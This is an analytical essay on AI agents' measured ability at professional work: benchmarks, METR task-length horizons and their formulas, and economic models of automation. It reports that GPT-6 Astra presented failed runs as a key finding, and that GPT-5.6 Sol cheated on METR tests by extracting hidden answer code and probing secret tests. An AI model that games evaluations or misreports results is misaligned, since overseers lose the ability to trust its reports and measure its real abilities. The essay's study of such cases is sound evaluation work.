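By November the faults had become subtler. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model researched the 35 major works on the syllabus, wrote the texts, designed and programmed a website, and had other agents check the facts. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the next was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model confidently explained the rhythm of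 poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The AI made each correction in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem.

Mollick isn't sure whether these were failures of the AI, differences of taste or gaps in his own instructions. His doubt is reasonable, and it applies to many judgements of professional work. A human designer might also have started with something dull, but would probably have asked who the course was for. A client who has to tell the AI what good work looks like is still doing part of the job.

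### Arguments that relied on the early scores

As of November 2026, the best model completes about four in ten projects, so the 2.5% completion rate from October 2025 is no longer evidence that AI is nowhere near doing professional work. Many people used the figure to argue this, and it fairly described the agents of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues called "far from capable" of handling remote work by themselves.

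Outdated scores were still circulating in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a short description on the research group's benchmark site, put current scores in the "low single-digit percentages" that month. On 8 November, a reader commenting on another Epoch article cited 2.5% as the best result. The July scores had been public for four months by then, and Anthropic released the 41.3% result the next day.

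The rise weakens the gradual view most where it relies on limits to what AI can do. The patient camp's doubts about long and complex work are now much harder to defend as a general claim, although Fable 5.2 still fails 59% of the projects. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less affected because it relies on slow adoption.

People who hold the rapid view can cite the trend as evidence for Tawil's premise about AI's abilities, but not for the premises about layoffs and new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues, like Korinek, argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work could probably learn new occupations too. That argument is strong only for scores near the top of the scale. At 41%, people still do plenty of existing work better than AI does.

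This result also doesn't mean that AI can now take over 41% of freelance work. If an agency sent all 240 projects to Fable 5.2, it would get back about 99 usable products and 141 unusable ones, without labels, and somebody would have to examine all 240 to tell them apart. The judges needed only about 11 minutes per project because they could compare each product with the freelancer's finished version. The agency wouldn't have that version unless it had already paid a freelancer. The cost of checking, and how much of the gain it uses up, depend on the job.

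### Why 65% of a rubric is a rejected piece of work

Epoch AI has tested models in conditions closer to an ordinary workplace, using the work of its own staff. It began in February 2026 with one researcher, Anson Ho. The plan, described in Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, was to pick tasks that people regularly do, see how well AI does them, and check again as AI improves. AI failed every task Ho gave it, though he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

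Epoch then expanded the exercise into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports, with tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and staff grade the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. Each task has a rubric, a list of what an acceptable result must get right, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

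Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that models are two thirds of the way to automating the work. The points a model earns may also be the easy ones. Models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

A single mistake can spoil otherwise good work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot study of other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these blank results as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader could still award points for a clear question, working code and a well-organised write-up. But the finding was false, and a reader who trusted it would have been worse off than one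 who had no report. The memo on the veterinary clinics could likewise have met nine out of ten criteria and still recommended the wrong purchase.

Some 65% results are more useful than this. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded with information that it communicated little, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. An editor can see that fault at once and ask for a simpler version. A false research finding is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to understand the experiment and think to check the settings. Whether a partly successful draft saves time therefore depends less on its score than on how easily a person can find what is wrong with it.

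Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow the same pattern, each once a model gets everything important right. If so, employers would see little change while scores climb from 30% to 90%, then much more over the last few points. This may be one reason AI's effect on the economy has lagged so far behind its test scores.

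The practice makes the November results look worse for AI than they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met the standard for employees on any task. But if Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, so this result partly reflects how the tasks were selected. The scores are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models met the lower standard for outside contractors when analysing a data centre.

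Hong's account of the research tasks describes weaknesses that anyone who has supervised a junior researcher would recognise. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious problem for any system that relies on an AI critic to reach a professional standard. All of this evidence comes from one small research organisation, whose staff wrote the tasks and graded the answers. Its standards may be stricter than those of most employers, and its work requires an unusual amount of judgement.

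### Finding the right file and following the rules

In GDPval and the freelance projects, somebody has gathered the relevant files in advance. In *APEX-Agents*, by Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), agents must find the files themselves. The researchers' employer, Mercor, which sells access to experts, had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days, sending each other messages and producing spreadsheets and slides. The teams created 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by searching through this material.

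Most of the tasks are short. Other experts took an average of about 1.4 hours per task on a sample of 96. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to send a message with the answer. In one example, the agent has to give a company's price-earnings ratio, which is easy to calculate once the agent has found the share price in the team's valuation model and the earnings in the right set of annual accounts.

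An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, of which there are usually about four. The best model in early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of its attempts and met 39.5% of the criteria on average. The full passes account for 24 of those 39.5 points, which leaves 15.5 points for the other 76% of attempts, so the model met about a fifth of the criteria in a failed attempt on average. These failures were seldom near misses of the kind that Epoch describes. An agent that opens the wrong spreadsheet, for example, will tend to get everything after that wrong as well.

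The low scores on such short tasks are further evidence that length is not the main obstacle. But the scores are low partly because the experts could try the leading models on a task while writing it and revise it in response, so the final set favours questions that those models did poorly on. Several generations of models have come out since, so the 24% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

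More recent tests of the same general kind give higher numbers. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wide range of occupations, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 59.3% for the company's new model in September 2026, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for OpenAI's previous model. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 50.0% on OpenAI's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks. These tests are scored differently, so the percentages are only loosely comparable. Still, most people would expect a colleague who can solve research problems in mathematics to manage routine data science, and this expectation does not carry over to AI.

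ORGWorld simulates nine-hour working days in which an agent has to keep up with changing responsibilities and follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. The best model's result matters more than the others' for judging what AI can do. An employer might still consider that model too unreliable, since it failed to complete about three days in ten.

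Together, these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 AI benchmarks with the task lists in O*NET. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test questions, and the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. The gap is clearly large, although Mercor has a reason to point it out because it earns money by making such tests.

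In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that tests shouldn't choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, which they say GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They argue that many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, so their own test concentrates on fields such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect AI to matter most. This makes sense for an investor who wants to follow the leading models. It is less suitable for estimating how much of the whole economy's work AI can do, because it leaves out government and property.

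### Who can tell whether the work is good enough

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers would like AI to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects. It opens both versions of a project in the proper programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted the judge until its pass rate for older models matched the human judges' rate of about 3%, then tested it on two new models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It passed too many projects, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did.

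The center's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To discover that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. An AI that can't reliably operate the software won't do that and will accept the picture as genuine. The new models' work also looks better than the old models' did, so a careless judge is more likely to be impressed by it.

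Automatic grading works when the answer is a matter of fact. Such tasks are verifiable, meaning that a person or a program can check the result quickly and clearly. Vidgen and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether each answer met each criterion, such as stating the correct ratio, and it agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time. But Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for the freelance projects and abandoned them, because a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

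The same problem occurs in software, where automatic checks are most common. Programmers write tests to check whether code behaves as intended, and many AI benchmarks count a task as done when the tests pass. In early 2026, METR had maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to accept, review AI-written code that had passed such tests. They would have rejected about half of it. Tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check, and maintainers also consider whether a change breaks something elsewhere and whether the next programmer can understand it. For that kind of code, a benchmark that relies on tests alone would overstate the share of usable work by a factor of about two.

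## How long a task AI can finish, and how reliably

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% task-length horizon. METR's researchers find out how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, then estimate the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. By November 2026 the longest horizons had reached about a working week. Two days before METR published that result, OpenAI reported that agents at the company finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an hour of human work means something different in each.

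### From timed tasks to a success curve

Agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to carry out many steps in a row, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If so, the time a task takes a person should be a fair guide to how hard it is for AI. Length made little difference to how well AI did on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but those came from 23 fields. Within one kind of work, such as software, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

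METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt a task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

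p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t) to the power b. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowers the odds by the same factor whether the task grows from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

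For example, in August 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed these figures on the forum LessWrong. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25) to the power b must equal 4, which gives b = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.8. With b known, the formula gives the horizon for any other level of reliability.

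| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 min | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 9 min | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | about 4 min | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about half a minute | Extrapolated |

The last row should not be quoted as a measurement. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and because a few faulty tasks could change the answer completely. The 99% figure also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If GPT-5 instead had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply a 99% horizon of two minutes, four times the figure in the table.

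The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task by METR's definition is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

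### What lies behind a 50% chance

A 50% success rate could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never the other half. GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

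Running the agent again therefore helps with the mixed third but not with the tasks it always fails. Those tasks also help explain why the 99% horizon can be so short, since that horizon averages over all tasks of a given length. GPT-5 may well have been reliable on particular hour-long tasks, but a firm could have identified those and handed them over only after checking many results.

Narayanan and Kapoor found that agents' consistency improves more slowly than their capability. METR reports very similar trends for its 50% and 80% horizons and expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. Both findings can be true. If the 50% horizon h doubles while b stays constant, the 80% horizon doubles too, so agents become more reliable on any task of fixed length. But on tasks near the new 50% horizon, they fail as often as earlier agents did near the old one. Someone who gives agents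 longer tasks with each new model would therefore see little improvement in reliability.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the delay between a first success and dependable work. With GPT-5's value of b, the 50% horizon is about 280 times the 99% horizon, or just over eight doublings. If horizons double every seven months, a model that does a given task 99% of the time would arrive almost five years after one that does it half the time. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is nearly two and a half years. Both figures depend on the least certain part of the curve, but such a delay could explain why an employer who needs near-perfect work is unimpressed by a model that impresses a researcher.

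### From seven months to less than four

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it slightly more than triples each year. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
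| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, growth looks faster when measured from a later start date. Comparing the columns shows that changing the tasks shortened the two recent doubling times by about a fifth, even though the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 (confidence interval 117 to 480), while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

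The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities, which are relevant to AI research and development, are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year.

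METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, supports this rate. Going from 320 minutes to a 40-hour week in about ten months takes nearly three doublings, or one every three and a half months. But the drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months overstates how much progress has sped up since March 2025, because the seven-month figure averages over the slow early years. The new figure, about 110 days, is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 but longer than the one for models since 2024, so it is weak evidence of any further acceleration during 2026.

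Today's horizons are also less certain than the old ones. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has much longer tasks, but most of its human times are again estimates, according to Faisal, probably because timing several people on a week-long task means paying each of them for a week, and some will fail.

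Models have also started to cheat on these tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how such runs were scored. Counting cheating as failure could understate what the model can do when it works honestly, while counting it as success would credit the model for exploiting a flaw in the test.

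In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of the hardest software tasks in its old suite. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the results to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

### Two attempts to break the trend

Statisticians examined the method in autumn 2026. Both re-analyses below leave the growth rate mostly unchanged but cast doubt on individual horizons.

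Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data, using methods also used in school testing to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together. They found that difficulty barely rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere rises almost as METR assumes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold growth.

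The flat stretch affects the GPT-5 example because the model's 80% horizon, 25 minutes, falls within it. If 3-minute and 25-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, a small error in the estimated success rate could move the 80% horizon across most of the range between them. The flat stretch matters less for current 50% horizons, which are far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also got better predictions by giving all models the same steepness b instead of fitting one for each. This is consistent with METR's observation that the 50% and 80% trends run in parallel. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it does not build the trend into the result.

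The other re-analysis concerns how long the tasks take people. METR treats the average time of successful attempts as a task's exact length, although contractors usually made only about four attempts and some of those failed. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed far more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, since a task that some experts cannot finish is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

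The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger contractors, a possibility the public data cannot rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

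Neither analysis tests whether horizons for software apply to other work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that one benchmark. They depend on the type of task and on whose completion times are used. METR agrees, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, a model with a horizon of a working week on software-like tasks could have a horizon of an hour or less on other work.

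### Tasks that need judgement

The suite's tasks are verifiable because a program has to score them. Much professional work is judgement-heavy, meaning that success is hard to define or slow to become clear. For example, a bad choice of research question may look reasonable for a year.

AI developers can make faster progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can score a mathematical answer or a piece of code thousands of times a day. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

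METR's recent tests of individual models also found better performance on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, despite its strong results on the hard software tasks. In September, METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which entries are ranked by time. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication, but METR approved the final wording.

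For the November update, METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of the tests useful. According to the same article, Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

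These two verdicts are consistent if a design can be competent enough to pass the bar but still not worth running, like many sound research proposals. They are hard to reconcile if passing means that METR would use the design. Faisal's wording suggests the first reading, since he writes that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use in its research. On either reading, the models improved noticeably in a year but have not yet replaced any of METR's own work designing evaluations.

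In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This November task is probably based on the set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September. Philosophical arguments have no answer key apart from the opinions of informed readers, so such a test can measure only how closely a model's scores match theirs. A poor match might mean that the model reasons badly or that it holds a defensible view the raters didn't share, a doubt that seldom arises with coding tasks.

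METR has too few judgement-heavy tasks to fit a trend. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. This gives the gradual view some support, but it doesn't show that progress on these tasks is slow. Nobody can measure the trend, and it could be nearly as fast as the one for code.

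### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Some of the best evidence on ordinary work comes from AI companies, which record what their staff ask agents to do. OpenAI published its figures on 18 November 2026 in *The jagged frontier*, the second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

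| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work affected the success rate more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents that fail half their assignments can still be worth a lot to the people using them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for the computing their coding agents use.

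Applied to the middle of each band in the table, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes for March. For October, it gives about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew more than two and a half times in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This would mean that capability improved much faster than reliability, but two bands are very little data. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes for March and from 12 to 21 minutes for October. Researchers may also have given agents harder work in October, which would hide some of the improvement.

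The writer and investor Ramez Naam used these data to criticize METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google data come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's newest model. According to Faisal, Naam puts the internal horizons at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI.

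Naam took the longer figures in this comparison from an extrapolation, not from METR's own measurements. The extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. The ratios also depend on which model is used. The ratios of 33 and 41 pair each company's model with that company's internal data. When Naam instead uses 26.7 hours, an estimate for the best models available on 1 September, the ratios rise to 133 and 177. The lower ratios are fairer, because people at Google may not have been using the best model of that date.

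METR and OpenAI also count human hours differently. METR's two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. OpenAI's estimates concern work inside a company whose researchers know the code. Suppose a repair takes an outsider two hours and an insider 30 minutes. An agent that can just manage the repair would be rated at two hours on METR's scale and half an hour on an insider's, a fourfold difference even if both scales require the same reliability.

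Success also means something different in each case. METR's agents have to satisfy a scoring program on a task with clear instructions, whereas an OpenAI researcher may give vague instructions, change the goal halfway or step in because it is quicker than waiting. METR's earlier work found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks, so its researchers would have predicted a large gap between its chart and office work.

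Naam answers three objections in an addendum. The first is that the Epoch index may be the wrong basis for the conversion. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This is hard to test because Anthropic has published much less of this kind of data, which Naam criticises. The third is that some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible even for a perfect agent.

If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 26. If a fifth were impossible, the horizon would be about 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of nearly three, but not 33. Combined with the insider's factor of four, they would reduce the ratio from 33 to about three, although both factors are guesses that nobody has measured.

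Naam is right that a horizon of a working week does not mean that an employee can hand over a week's work and get it back finished. This does not support his stronger claim that the chart is wrong, because METR never presented it as a measure of work inside companies. The internal data weaken any argument that goes directly from the chart to the automation of jobs. They also show fast progress, since the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled between March and October.

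OpenAI's own announcements show how easily the length of task an AI can sometimes finish gets confused with the length it can finish reliably. *The view inside OpenAI*, the September part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next month, OpenAI estimated that agents failed or needed help with 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both statements can be true, because an agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail or need help with most half-day ones. The 65% figure is more useful to a research manager deciding what to delegate.

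## Why automating tasks does not automate the job

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five or perhaps ten years. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts, he was nearly right about the technology. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, which spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. Yet hospitals are short of radiologists, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report.

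Improving one task may not improve the whole job. Another step may stay slow, one error may spoil the rest of the work, somebody may have to check the results, or the job may depend on things that nobody has written down.

### One slow step limits the whole job

A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the gain for the whole job. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they are, and the job now takes 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI speeds up a share s of the hours by a factor f, the general formula is:

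speed-up of the job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

Making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to 5, because the 20 hours of work it doesn't do would remain. Using the original AI, which is ten times as fast, for 10 of those 20 hours as well would raise the speed-up slightly more, to 5.3. An AI that handles one more kind of task can therefore be worth more to an employer than a much faster one. Amodei's remark that a worker might produce ten times as much once AI does 90% of the job follows from the same formula, if AI's share takes no time.

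Ben Jones and co-authors applied similar reasoning to science, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). They estimate that if AI did all the research work that needs no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Under the formula, output can rise at most fourfold if a quarter of the work still happens at a laboratory bench.

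Economists often describe the same limit in terms of weak links, an idea that Charles Jones used in 2011 to explain how a shortfall in one input holds back everything that depends on it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, build a version of it into a model of firms. Each firm in their main example needs both coding and writing, and its competence is the harmonic mean of its skill at each:

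competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

If competence is the harmonic mean of two skills, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8. An AI tool that raised her coding to 90 would raise her competence to only 1.98, a gain of 10%. Raising her writing from 1 to 2 instead would bring her competence to 3.3. Imas and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for illustration and did not estimate it from data. In a real firm, a strong skill might make up for a weak one more easily, and the weak skill would then limit competence less.

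### Ten good steps can make a bad result

A badly done step can ruin the steps around it, while a slow one just adds time. If a job has ten steps, AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error spoils the result, AI will get the whole job right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). To get the whole job right 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

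In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production around this kind of multiplication and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The simple calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. Those assumptions fit the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index badly, since AI did no worse on the longer ones. Agents catch some of their own mistakes, and some jobs are hard for AI from the first step, so the 60% is more useful as a warning about unchecked work than as a prediction.

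Kremer's multiplication has a more surprising consequence once a person shares the job with a machine. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. The economist Alex Imas sets out the model step by step in a separate essay, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it. A machine can do a task at a fixed quality θ. If the firm automates k of the tasks, the worker spreads her hours over the rest:

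- Output before automation: (ah/n)ⁿ
- Output after automation: θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a machine takes over five of a job's ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, so their quality doubles. Output is the product of the ten task qualities, so it stays the same even if the machine does its five tasks only half as well as she did. If the machine does better than that, output rises. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and because of it partial automation can raise workers' earnings. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many people AI will displace when tasks depend on each other.

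The model overstates the benefit to the worker because it assumes that twice the time always gives twice the quality. The analyst who assessed the veterinary clinics would not learn twice as much from a two-hour call with the seller as from a one-hour call. Higher output per worker also doesn't guarantee more jobs, because the number of jobs depends on demand, as in the Jevons paradox. In an example from Imas, ten people who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. The firm then needs one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, and twenty if lower prices lead them to buy two hundred.

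Links between steps can also favour AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can take over runs of neighbouring steps. It shows that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever is relatively better at it can fail. A firm may let AI do a step that people do better, because handing that step to a person and then back to AI would cost more than the loss of quality. In that case, a person's advantage on a single task does not protect it from automation if AI does the tasks on either side.

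### What checking costs

The previous calculations leave out the cost of checking the AI's work. Let the cost of doing a task yourself be 1, and let c be the cost of running the AI and reviewing its work. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability p, and you notice every failure and redo the task by hand. The expected cost of delegating is then c + (1 − p), so delegating is cheaper than doing the task yourself only if p is greater than c.

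Suppose a memo takes you two hours to write, the AI costs as much as six minutes of your time, and reviewing its draft takes half an hour. Then c is 0.3, and delegating is worthwhile if the AI succeeds more than 30% of the time. At a 50% success rate, you save the equivalent of 24 minutes per memo on average, and at 25% you lose six.

When runs are expensive, an AI may need a high success rate to break even. The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200. If a run cost $50 and checking it cost $30, the AI would need to succeed 40% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded 41.3% of the time, would just about break even. If a run used the full $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 in July, and checking still cost $30, the required success rate would be 90%.

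These calculations assume that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time and c is again 0.3, but the reviewer misses one failure in five, and each missed failure causes damage worth 40 times the cost of doing the task by hand. The expected cost of delegating is then 0.3 + 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40), or 1.18. This is more than the cost of doing the work by hand, even though the AI succeeds three times as often as the simple rule requires. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), a firm gives a task to AI only when that costs less after including the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation.

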